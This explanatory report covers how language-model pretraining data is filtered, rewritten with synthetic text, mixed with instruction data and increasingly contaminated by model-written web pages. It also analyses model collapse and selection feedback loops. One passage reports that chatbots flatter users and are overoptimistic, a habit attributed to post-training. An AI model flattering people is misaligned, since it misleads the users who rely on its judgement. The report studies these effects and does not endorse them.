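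Rules for removing personal information require judgement. Ettinger and colleagues point out that a conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer. They filtered the PDFs in Olmo 3's corpus by whether each document was of a type intended for the public, a rule that would keep the paper and drop the statement. A language model classified the documents, and the rule removed 4.9 percent of those remaining at that stage.

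Filters that remove so little can't make any kind of text much more common overall. By the $1/Z$ bound, a filter that keeps 92 percent of documents raises a document's probability by at most 9 percent. But it can have a large effect on what follows a particular prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 raw documents contain a request for help with a burglary, followed by help in 90 and a refusal in 10. A filter applied to the replies might remove 95 percent of the helpful documents and none of the refusals. Refusals would then follow 69 percent of the remaining requests, up from 10 percent.

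A filter that reacts to the request itself would remove both kinds of document at the same rate, so refusals would stay at 10 percent. Google's stated policy fits either kind of filter, so it can't by itself explain why Gemma 2's base model refuses some harmful requests.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on filtering out a body of knowledge. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They made a blocklist by using a Llama model to extract technical terms from about 24,000 documents. The stricter filter dropped every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.4 percent of the main corpus. In the final stage of training, a milder version sent flagged documents to a trained classifier, which cleared nearly half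 of them, so the stricter filter probably removed a good deal of ordinary science.

The researchers tested the models on a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions about the filtered topics. Choosing the longest answer every time scores 46 percent on this set, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. They showed no apparent net loss in general knowledge, common sense and reading. Even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, they regained little of the filtered knowledge.

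But when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as readily as the unfiltered one. The filter therefore largely succeeded if its hidden objective was to keep the models ignorant of the subject, but not if the objective was to make them refuse to discuss it.

O'Brien and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents to contain false information, then mixed the results into the final stage of training. They found no compelling evidence that this worked better than filtering alone, and training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological concepts, while the scattered falsehoods never formed a coherent set of beliefs. More generally, a predictor may not learn the property that a writer meant the text to have.

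Filtering can also affect later safety training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests filters that work on individual tokens and filters that remove whole documents. Models trained on data without medical content recognised medical text almost as well as models trained on unfiltered data, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Filtering tokens made it easier to train the models to refuse medical questions, while filtering documents made it harder.

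Earlier research found that models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text were worse at recognising it. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a model can recognise a subject missing from its training data by the unfamiliar words, but toxic remarks often consist of ordinary words in a hostile context. A developer who removes too much toxic text may therefore weaken the model's ability to recognise the toxic language it should avoid.

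The timing of safety data also matters. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models were safer in ordinary use if this data entered at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through. The paper describes an earlier project that used synthetic data to make unsafe text safer while keeping as much of its information as possible, which made models much more robust to later fine-tuning on harmless data.

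### Rewriting web pages

Developers more often rewrite text to increase the supply. Su and colleagues note that strict filters leave too little unique text for training runs of 15 trillion tokens. Repeating the same pages brings diminishing returns after about four passes. Rewriting lets developers train on new versions of pages they value and of pages they would otherwise discard.

Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion, or 30 percent, are synthetic. Mistral NeMo, an instruction-tuned model with 12 billion parameters, generated them from web pages using five prompts. One prompt, used on both low-quality and high-quality pages, was for a paraphrase in English "as in sentences on Wikipedia". The other four, used only on high-quality pages, were for up to eight questions with answers, a condensed passage, a list of facts, and a rewrite of the page's knowledge. With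 all five prompts, the model turned 451 billion tokens of high-quality text into about 1.5 trillion.

The prompts specify content as well as style. The one for rewriting knowledge names academic and professional disciplines to focus on and tells the model to disregard anything without "useful facts or knowledge". If a hobbyist's post on grafting apple trees began with a story about learning from a grandfather, the rewrite would probably omit the story and keep only the grafting method.

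Rewriting differs mathematically from filtering. Let $R(x' \mid x)$ be the probability that the rewriter turns page $x$ into text $x'$. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the corpus consists of rewrites and, for simplicity, all the pages come from one distribution $p$, the target distribution is

$$D(x') = (1-\lambda)\,p(x') + \lambda \sum_x p(x)\,R(x' \mid x)$$

A filter can only make existing text more common, by a factor of at most $1/Z$. Rewriting has no such limit, because $R$ can produce text that never appears in $p$. To predict the rewritten text well, the new model has to learn how the rewriter responds to its prompts, including any habits the rewriter acquired in post-training. Su and colleagues removed openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:", which are one obvious sign of an assistant, but the assistant's way of organising and phrasing information remains.

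Su and colleagues found that synthetic data raised average test scores but lowered some individual scores. They trained models with eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. Replacing low-quality pages with rewrites raised the average score on ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0, though MMLU fell from 48.2 to 47.1. Replacing four of eight repetitions of high-quality pages with a mix of synthetic data raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. Su and colleagues suggest that misinformation from the rewriter may explain some of the drops, but they did not check whether the rewrites were accurate or faithful to the originals.

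They also trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which trained on the same amount of text. But Llama did better on six of the other nine tests, so the new model's average advantage across all ten was only half a point. The rest of the two models' training data also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting.

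Later comparisons suggest that the style matters a great deal. Yu and Xiong trained models either on web pages alone or on equal parts web pages and rewrites, and scored them on their version of CORE:

| Training text | 400M parameters | 1.4B parameters | 2.8B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages only | 19.0 | 28.6 | 35.4 |
| Half Wikipedia-style rewrites | 19.5 | 28.3 | 34.0 |
| Half rewrites by Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning | 20.1 | 29.0 | 35.6 |

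Wikipedia-style rewriting helped the smallest model slightly and harmed the largest. Both kinds of rewrite also left out more of the original pages' key points than Yu and Xiong's own rewriter did. They trained that rewriter to preserve content, and it gave better scores at all three model sizes.

Ettinger and colleagues tested Nemotron-CC's rewrites as candidates for Olmo 3's midtraining. They kept the set with questions and answers, which raised scores on non-science multiple-choice questions by 1.9 points over the top 5 percent of web pages. They rejected the four other sets because those did worse than natural text. In this case, a format close to that of the tests helped, but cleaner prose alone did not.

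Developers may choose a rewriting model for reasons unrelated to style, such as licensing. The Olmo 3 team found that an existing dataset of rewritten mathematics pages worked well, but Llama models had written it and its licence was restrictive. The team therefore used the same prompt with Alibaba's Qwen3 to generate 5.6 billion tokens of new text.

### Instructions and dialogue before post-training

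Developers can also put examples of an assistant's work into the base model's training data. According to Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2 (2024), the developers added "high-quality multi-task instruction data" during pretraining to make the model better at following instructions and at learning tasks from examples in a prompt. They also used Qwen models to filter the corpus and write some of it, so those models influenced the data before Qwen2's own post-training began.

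Olmo 3's published midtraining mix allows a closer look. Its instruction data comes from Tulu 3, a collection made for fine-tuning assistants, and Flan, a large set of tasks phrased as instructions. Grouping the published sources by type gives these shares:

| Type of text | Share of tokens | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and PDFs | 32% | 11% |
| Code | 20% | 12% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19% | 15% |
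| Synthetic questions and answers | 14% | 54% |
| Worked reasoning | 8% | 1% |
| Instructions with responses | 6% | 7% |

The instruction data makes up about 0.1 percent of the tokens in pretraining and midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues saved it for the end because there was too little of it to matter among trillions of tokens, and because it affects test scores so strongly that it would have made other sources harder to compare.

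To measure its value, they trained on an intermediate version of the mix with and without the instructions and worked reasoning, keeping the number of tokens the same. Including both raised the average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and improved scores in every group of tests, with the largest gain in mathematics, from 43.1 to 48.7. Because both kinds of text were added together, the effect of the instructions alone is unknown. But the gains show why developers include such data even if they don't care how a base model behaves in conversation.

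Chat models use special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When the team left these markers in the Tulu 3 data, the base model produced them in its answers and its GSM8K score fell from 49 percent to zero, mainly because the markers disrupted the program that reads the answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46 percent. The team removed the chat template altogether and separated messages with blank lines, but the training text still contained requests followed by helpful responses.

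### Why such a model no longer predicts the raw web

On the raw web, the text after "How do I graft an apple tree?" and a blank line might be an answer, another question from a list, an advertisement, or a forum member's complaint that someone already asked this. In instruction data, the next text is nearly always an answer. A model trained on both should give an answer more probability than a model trained only on raw web text would, even when the prompt doesn't mention an assistant.

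The number of documents in a mix matters as well as the number of tokens, because each document has one beginning. Short documents therefore have a large influence on what a model predicts at the start of a text. The multiple-choice items that GPT-4o mini wrote from Reddit threads average 58 tokens, but they make up about 43 percent of the documents in Olmo 3's midtraining mix. A perfect predictor of that mix would begin with such an item about 43 percent of the time. The real model's rate probably rises only part of the way to that figure, because midtraining is short and a stage with longer documents follows it.

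Most of Olmo 3's main mix still comes from web pages, with a few additions, so the model should continue a newspaper article or a recipe mostly as a web predictor would. Calling it a web predictor is less accurate when the prompt is a bare question, which more closely resembles the additions, and even the web pages are heavily filtered.

The model is still a base model in the usual sense, but the text it predicts now includes exam questions, rewritten pages and cooperative responses that developers added to improve the finished assistant. Ettinger and colleagues released checkpoints from each stage, so outsiders can measure the change by comparing how well the model predicts unfiltered web pages before and after midtraining.

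## How much web text is now written by models

Developers add some model-written text to a corpus on purpose, such as Nemotron-CC's rewrites and Olmo 3's multiple-choice questions. Some also comes from Common Crawl, which collects the chatbot text that people have published online in large amounts since late 2022. Estimates of model-written text's share of the web range from 10 to 50 percent, depending mostly on which pages the researchers count. These estimates don't measure the share in a training corpus, which could be much lower or somewhat higher.

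### A quarter of crawlable pages

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the broadest estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which made up 58 percent of what Common Crawl had captured. They used detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a language model generated or revised a text.

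An estimated 23.6 percent of these pages were model-written in August 2026, with a 95 percent credible interval of 22.9 to 24.4. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Most of the growth since late 2021 came from domains with low PageRank, which scores a domain by how many other domains link to it and how important those are. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by this score. The top tier contains about 900 domains, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The two lowest tiers contain 99 percent of domains, including the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. These two tiers hold 70.5 percent of the pages and account for 79 percent of the growth.

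| Pages in August 2026 | Model-written |
|---|---|
| Most central tier | 11.6% |
| Least central tier | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |
| 150 to 299 words | 16.7% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |

These differences mostly remain when the groups are matched on the other characteristics. For example, the gap between .com and .gov narrows from 23.6 to 18.9 points.

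### Correcting for detector errors

A detector misses some model-written pages and flags some human ones, so the share of pages it flags is not the share that models wrote. Let $m$ be the true share, $s$ the fraction of model-written pages that the detector flags (its *sensitivity*), and $h$ the fraction of human-written pages that it flags by mistake. The flagged share $f$ is then

$$f = m\,s + (1-m)\,h, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{f-h}{s-h}$$

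Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags 75 percent of model-written pages and 5 percent of human-written ones. If it flags 8 percent of a snapshot, the true share of model-written pages is about 4 percent. If it flags 25 percent, the true share is about 29 percent. The flagged percentage therefore overstates the share when model-written text is rare and understates it when such text is common.

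To estimate $h$, Visokay and colleagues used the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when few people were publishing model-written text, and assumed that almost every flag on those pages was a mistake. Their main detector, Open Pangram, is a small Llama model fine-tuned to recognise AI text. It flagged 4.5 percent of the old English-only pages and 28.5 percent of the old bilingual ones (English plus at least one other language). To check their assumption, they ran a commercial detector from the same developer on 20,100 old pages. It flagged none of the 1,593 pages that Open Pangram had flagged, so the early flags were probably mistakes.

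Nobody has reliable labels for recent web pages, so the team estimated $s$ from benchmarks of texts with known authorship. Open Pangram detected 72 percent of the fully generated English text in one benchmark, but only 36 percent of the non-English text in another.

The full analysis is Bayesian. The team gave each error rate a range of plausible values instead of a single number, and estimated the rates together with the share of model-written pages. They let the false positive rate vary with a page's language, length, domain type and centrality, and let sensitivity vary with language. They weighted each group of pages by its size in the snapshot because they had deliberately oversampled the central domains.

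A second detector, Binoculars, also scored the English and bilingual pages, based on how predictable the text is to a pair of language models. The analysis assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently. This held for human text, where both flagged 5,278 of the old pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But they tended to miss the same model-written documents, which biases the estimate downwards.

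Binoculars flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, although it had caught between 34 and 73 percent of the model-written text in the benchmarks. Visokay and colleagues conclude that Binoculars is close to uninformative on real web pages, so their estimate relies mostly on one detector. The low overlap could also mean that Open Pangram wrongly flags recent pages more often than the analysis allows for.

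The detectors also face newer chatbots than many of those in the benchmarks, so the team let each error rate shift once, after 2021. Across 15 versions of the analysis that allowed this shift and let the model-written share change over time, the August 2026 estimate stayed between 22.3 and 24.2 percent. Without the shift it was 27.7 percent, but that version fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, the team instead let the false-positive rate drift gradually, and the estimate ended between 9 and 22 percent. The team could not tell from the pilot data which assumption was better, since a rise in flags can mean either more model-written pages or more mistakes. The narrow interval around 23.6 percent therefore depends on the assumption that the detectors' accuracy changed only once.

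The recent acceleration needs particular caution because nearly half of it comes from bilingual pages, where Open Pangram made the most mistakes before 2022. These are a quarter of all pages, and growth among them jumped from 2.7 to 9.2 points a year. Growth among English-only pages also rose, from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year, so errors on bilingual pages can't explain all of the acceleration.

### New pages and all pages

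In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to count only new pages. They took the earliest archived copy of each English page they sampled from the Internet Archive and ran a commercial Pangram detector on its longest paragraph. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35 percent of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives an even higher figure. Graphite is a marketing agency that advises companies on search traffic, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its researchers selected 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three detectors from different companies. The share that was mainly AI-generated reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025. All three detectors showed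 a similar trend, so the rise is less likely to come from one detector's faults.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of AI-written pages among both new pages and all pages. They sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and checked them for AI-written text with Open Pangram.

| Study | Pages counted | Date | Model-written |
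|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text | August 2026 | 33% |

Models write a larger share of new articles than of all pages in a web snapshot, because the snapshot also contains pages from before chatbots existed. If models wrote half of all new pages, and new pages made up a fifth of the snapshot, they would have written 10 percent of the snapshot. The actual proportion of new pages is hard to establish because, according to the Pew Research Center, which published Bestvater and colleagues' work, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are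 not a random sample.

The model-written share of all pages can keep rising after the share of new articles levels off. If a fifth of a snapshot's pages are replaced each year and models write half of the replacements, the overall share rises by 9 points a year when it is at 5 percent, and by about 5 points a year when it is at 24 percent. Growth should therefore slow after the plateau Graphite found, but Visokay and colleagues found that it sped up. The model-written share may be rising faster among pages Graphite left out, such as shop listings and pages in other languages. People may also be using chatbots to rewrite old pages, or the detector may be making more mistakes.

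The gap between 10 and 33 percent for English pages is more puzzling, because both teams used Open Pangram on snapshots a month apart. Part of the gap comes from which pages they counted. If about 58 percent of English pages have enough text to be counted, and none of the others are model-written, then the 33 percent figure is equivalent to about 19 percent of all English pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of all English pages. They describe this range as bracketing Pew's figure, but 10 percent is below it.

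Different cut-offs for flagging a page as model-written probably explain some of the remaining gap. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew flagged only about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5 percent of English-only pages in the other study. A stricter cut-off also misses more model-written pages, and the Pew team did not correct for this.

### From the web to a training corpus

Developers can't use these percentages directly as the model-written share of a corpus, partly because the studies count pages and models train on tokens. Model-written text is about twice as common among pages of at least 300 words as among shorter ones, so its share of words should be somewhat higher than its share of pages. If short, medium and long pages averaged 100, 225 and 1,000 words, and model-written pages were as long as human ones within each group, 24 percent of pages would be about 28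 percent of words. But Visokay and colleagues assumed that detectors are equally sensitive to long and short text. If detectors catch more of the model-written text on long pages, the true difference is smaller.

A flagged page may also contain plenty of human writing. In one benchmark of text that people wrote together with a language model, the model produced 77 percent of the tokens in the median document. Graphite's results suggest that mixed authorship is fairly uncommon, at least in a form that detectors recognise. Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9 percent of the articles it checked, and GPTZero labelled 6.4 percent as mixed. However, Graphite did not test how well the detectors handle an AI draft that a person has rewritten.

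Old crawls considerably lower the share of model-written text in a pretraining corpus. Only about 15 of the 104 snapshots behind Olmo 3's web text date from after ChatGPT's release. If every snapshot contributed equally, and model-written pages made up an average of 10 percent of those 15 and none of the rest, they would be about 1.4 percent of the total. A corpus built only from 2026 snapshots would have a much higher share.

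Deduplication partly reverses this effect. A human-written page from 2015 may appear in dozens of snapshots, but a page from last month can appear in only one or two. Suppose ten snapshots contain the same 90 human pages, and the newest also contains 10 model-written ones. Model-written pages make up 1.1 percent of the combined collection, but 10 percent after exact copies are removed.

Removing near-copies might filter out many model-written pages if they share a template. But a chatbot can also turn one article into fifty versions with few long strings in common, and a deduplication program that looks for matching strings would keep most of them. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages are more alike in meaning than other pages, but string matching doesn't detect that kind of similarity.

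### How filtering changes the share

Quality filtering can move the share either way. If model-written pages pass a filter $r$ times as often as human ones, their share changes from $m$ to

$$m' = \frac{r\,m}{r\,m + 1 - m}$$

The table shows the result for three starting shares. The pass rates are illustrative, not measurements of any real filter.

| Share before filtering | If half as likely to pass | If twice as likely to pass |
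|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 4% |
| 24% | 14% | 39% |
| 33% | 20% | 50% |

Filtering could raise or lower the share of model-written text. A classifier trained on assistant responses may give chatbot prose higher scores, but a filter may also discard many of the small commercial sites where model-written text is most common. A filter that selected well-connected or institutional sites would lower the share even if it ignored prose style. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which detected AI use in only about 9 percent, mostly in small local outlets.

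FineWeb's developers looked for chatbot text in their corpus by counting words and phrases that ChatGPT often used, such as "delve" and "as a large language model", in each crawl they used. The frequency was roughly level until early 2023 and then rose steeply. This is good evidence that chatbot text increased, but it does not show what percentage of the corpus is chatbot text, because people also use these phrases and much chatbot text contains none of them.

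Word counts can also become less useful as chatbots change. Bestvater and colleagues tracked 27 words and phrases typical of AI on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. These terms appeared about 12 times per 10,000 words in early 2023, 26 times in early 2024, and 26 times again in early 2026. Between early 2024 and early 2026, em dashes rose from about 5 to 11 per 10,000 words. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary might have concluded that chatbot text had stopped spreading.

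### What model-written text carries

Most model-written web text probably comes from chatbots rather than base models, and people publish it as blog posts, product descriptions and advice. A later model trained on those pages therefore also learns habits that post-training rewarded in the chatbots.

Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages averaged 0.70 on a scale of positive sentiment, compared with 0.34 for other pages. They connect this to chatbots' tendency to flatter users and be overoptimistic, but they did not test whether post-training caused it. Subject matter could explain part of the difference, since model-written text is most common on .com sites and advertisements are positive whoever writes them. Dolezal and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the spread of AI text had made writing styles more uniform or factual errors more frequent.

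Bestvater and colleagues found that constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" had almost tripled since 2023, though they are still rare. They suggest that such habits arise when some kinds of writing are over-represented in training data. If so, the original cause could be data selection rather than reward. We can't tell which it was by counting published text, and a later model can learn the habit either way.

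The share of model-written text in the corpus affects how readily that happens. In the earlier example, where a reward-trained chatbot wrote a tenth of the corpus, a polished prompt had a 53 percent chance of being the chatbot's work. That chance would rise to 76 percent if the chatbot wrote 24 percent of the corpus, and fall to 17 percent if it wrote 2 percent. The same polished prompt should therefore produce mostly chatbot-like text from a model trained on a recent crawl, and mostly human-like text from one trained mainly on old crawls.

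## What happens when selected outputs are trained on again

When someone posts a chatbot's answer online, it can enter the corpus of a later model, whose answers can be posted and trained on in turn. The effect of this *feedback loop* depends on whether anyone selects among the outputs before the next model trains on them. If no one does, errors can build up from one generation of models to the next, which researchers call model collapse. Selection can move each generation further towards whatever the people selecting prefer, so a mild preference may eventually have a large effect.

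### Retraining without selection

*LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, 2025) describes model collapse as a loss of information about the original data when a language model trains repeatedly, and mainly, on its own earlier outputs. The best-known result is from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which demonstrated collapse in OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists three sources of error behind it: a finite sample misses some of what a model could write, a network may be unable to represent its training distribution exactly, and training may not find the best fit the network allows.

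Sampling error alone can change a corpus substantially over many generations. Suppose that 10 percent of documents have some style, that every model reproduces the proportions in its corpus exactly, and that each new corpus consists of 1,000 documents written by the latest model. The style's share in the next corpus will typically be off by about 1 percentage point, and the following generation starts from that new share. The average over many such chains stays at 10 percent, because increases and decreases balance out, but after 100 generations the typical deviation in a single chain is about 9 points. Rare styles are the most likely to disappear. A style found in one document in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the next corpus, and it can't return after that because later models learn only from documents without it.

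In this example, each corpus replaces the one before. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurs if the data accumulates and models train on the original and synthetic text together. If each generation in the example adds its 1,000 documents to a growing pile, later additions make up less and less of the pile and have little effect on it. The typical deviation then stays below 0.8 points, however many generations follow. This protection holds even though the human share of the pile shrinks towards zero, because the growing pile dilutes each new error.

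Accumulating data doesn't repair existing errors, though. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if developers keep combining all earlier generations in fixed proportions, and samples are unlimited, the distribution stops changing and so never returns to that of the real data. If real data instead keeps a constant share of each round's training text, and there is no selection, the models converge to the best fit to the real data. This holds provided that they start near that fit and that it is close enough to the real data for the amount of synthetic data used. An earlier proof covered only mixes with up to a third synthetic data.

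### Why researchers still disagree about collapse

Part of the dispute over model collapse is about what the term means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict, and argues that people have turned a nuanced question into an oversimplified threat. Depending on the definition, a model collapses if its error grows without limit, if its outputs narrow to a few types, or if it amplifies artefacts from earlier models.

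*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained purely on real data, even though its error stays bounded. Whether this counts as a success therefore depends on the standard of comparison. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), as little as 0.1 percent of synthetic data can stop a model's generalisation from improving. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) says that around 1 percent can change how models improve with scale, and argues that communities with little real text have the most to lose.

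Even when synthetic text halts progress, it may do very little harm. If 0.1 percent of a corpus is synthetic and a predictor matches the corpus perfectly, it gives every human document at least 99.9 percent of the probability that a perfect predictor of human text would. Its loss on human text is therefore at most 0.001 nats per document above the minimum. More data of the same mix can't remove this excess, but few people would notice it. A real network could do worse, for instance by overfitting to artefacts in the synthetic text. *Context Collapse* describes such overfitting as a greater risk for larger models under some conditions.

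The evidence from pretraining covers few generations. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined one round of large-scale training on synthetic text, so it cannot show whether small losses compound over further rounds. It found that synthetic text did not necessarily worsen performance on held-out text, and that the right type and proportion brought substantial benefits, even though the range of short word sequences narrowed. Textbook-style synthetic data, however, showed patterns typical of collapse.

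A network's errors can have a consistent direction, such as overusing common phrases, even if nobody prefers one output to another. This overuse is not a hidden objective, because nobody selected the text for those phrases.

### Choosing among a model's outputs

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* left human filtering of model outputs to future work. Ferbach and colleagues analyse this filtering and give an example from image generation. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, produces four images for a prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged images, so a model trained on it learns from images that users chose.

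In their mathematical version, a model with distribution $p_t$ produces $K$ samples and a person picks one. Each possible output $x$ has a reward $r(x)$, a number that expresses how much people like it, and the chance of picking sample $x_k$ is

$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

If one of two samples has a reward $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) higher than the other, people pick it two times in three. The next model trains only on the picked samples, without their rewards, and its training objective is still to fit the data.

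When $K$ is very large, the picks follow a simple rule:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

Here $Z_t$ is the average of $e^{r}$ over the current model's outputs. One round multiplies each output's probability by the exponential of its reward and then rescales, as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does at $\beta = 1$. After $t$ rounds the factor is $e^{t\,r(x)}$, which corresponds to a penalty of $\beta = 1/t$. Even with no change in settings, running more rounds therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

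Suppose a style makes up 10 percent of a model's outputs and its reward is $\ln 2$ higher than everything else's. In the large-$K$ limit, selection doubles the style's odds each round. With fewer samples to choose from, the picker often sees no example of the style, and its odds grow more slowly.

| Samples per choice | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 13% | 17% | 21% | 27% |
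| 4 | 10% | 15% | 23% | 32% | 44% |
| Very many | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 64% |

The preference in the bottom row is quite weak. Each round has the same effect as a filter that keeps every document in the style and half of the others. A filter would have to discard 15 in 16 of the other documents to get from 10 to 64 percent in one pass.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r(x)}$ rises every round by at least

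$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}\left[e^{r(x)}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that the first model can reach. In the example with very many samples, $e^{r}$ is 2 for the style and 1 for everything else. Its average starts at 1.1 and its variance at 0.09, so the guaranteed rise is 0.045. The actual rise in the first round is 0.082. Progress stops only when the variance is zero, which happens when every output that the model still produces has the same reward.

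When each model is trained on selected outputs from the previous one, the models converge to the first model's distribution restricted to its highest-reward outputs. Outputs with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so if people care about tone but not subject, the final model writes in one tone about the same range of subjects as the first. Selection can only increase the probability of outputs the first model could already produce. The proof assumes that rewards have an upper limit, that the first model sometimes reaches it, and that every model matches its training data exactly.

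### How human text holds the loop back

The result changes if each round also includes text from a fixed source, such as human writing. It need not be newly written, since the same human text can serve in every round. Write $\eta$ for the share of the training mix that comes from selected outputs. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r(x)}$ then still rises above its level in the fixed source. If $\eta$ is below $1/K$, the model also stays within a set distance of that source:

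$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \ln\frac{1-\eta}{1-K\eta}$$

The theorem assumes that the first model matches $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the distribution of the fixed source. With four samples per choice and a mix that is 10 percent selected outputs, the limit is 0.41 nats. As $K$ grows, the condition on $\eta$ becomes so strict that the theorem covers almost no synthetic data.

A later paper, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, gives an exact formula for the end point when $K$ is very large and people's preferences stay the same. In the doubling example, it reduces to one equation. If $h$ is the style's share in human text and $s$ is its share once the loop has settled, then

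$$s = (1-\eta)\,h + \eta\,\frac{2s}{1+s}$$

With $h$ at 10 percent and half of each round's data human, $s$ is 25 percent. A loop that begins with the style at 90 percent falls to the same 25. Other mixes give quite different results:

| Selected outputs in the mix | Style at 10% in human text | Style at 0.1% in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0.11% |
| 25% | 13% | 0.15% |
| 50% | 25% | 2.3% |
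| 75% | 57% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 80% |

The jump occurs around one half because selection roughly doubles a rare style's share of the outputs, which are then diluted by human text. If the selected outputs make up less than half of the mix, the dilution outweighs the doubling and the style stays close to its human frequency. Above one half, the style grows even if people hardly ever use it, until it is common enough for selection to have less effect. A stronger preference would lower this threshold, to one third if selection tripled the odds.

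### What the experiments did

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on images and simple clusters of points, using classifiers in place of people. Their main experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs divided equally among ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. They trained a generator on 50,000 of the photographs. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images with the current model, selected 2,500 by simulated choice, and trained the model on those.

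When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the outputs collapsed towards aeroplanes. A less direct reward, more relevant to data curation, was the classifier's confidence in an image's class, whatever that class was. The class proportions still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier tends to be more confident about some classes than others. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

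Language models can have the same problem. If a team filtered model-written text for clarity using a classifier that happened to score numbered lists higher, each round of filtering and training would produce more lists, even if nobody on the team preferred them.

Wei and colleagues ran a comparable test on text, using the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and a dataset of news items on world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 5,000 texts, a simulated reader who preferred sport selected 2,500, and the team fine-tuned the model on those. By the tenth round, sport made up more than 90 percent of the output. When the reader preferred science and technology, that topic came to dominate instead. Adding real news items limited both shifts, though less smoothly than the theory predicts. GPT-2 did not produce the four topics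 equally often even when all of its training data was real and evenly balanced.

### Selectors who disagree

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the model to raters with different and inconsistent preferences and still finds that the expected exponential reward improves.

Suppose that in the doubling example some selectors double the odds of the style, the rest halve them, and the mix contains no human text. Other styles survive only if more than a third of selectors oppose the style. If a fifth oppose it, the style still takes over, because text in other styles, once rare, shrinks by about a fifth each round. At 40 percent opposition the style settles at 80 percent of the text, and at 50 percent it settles at half.

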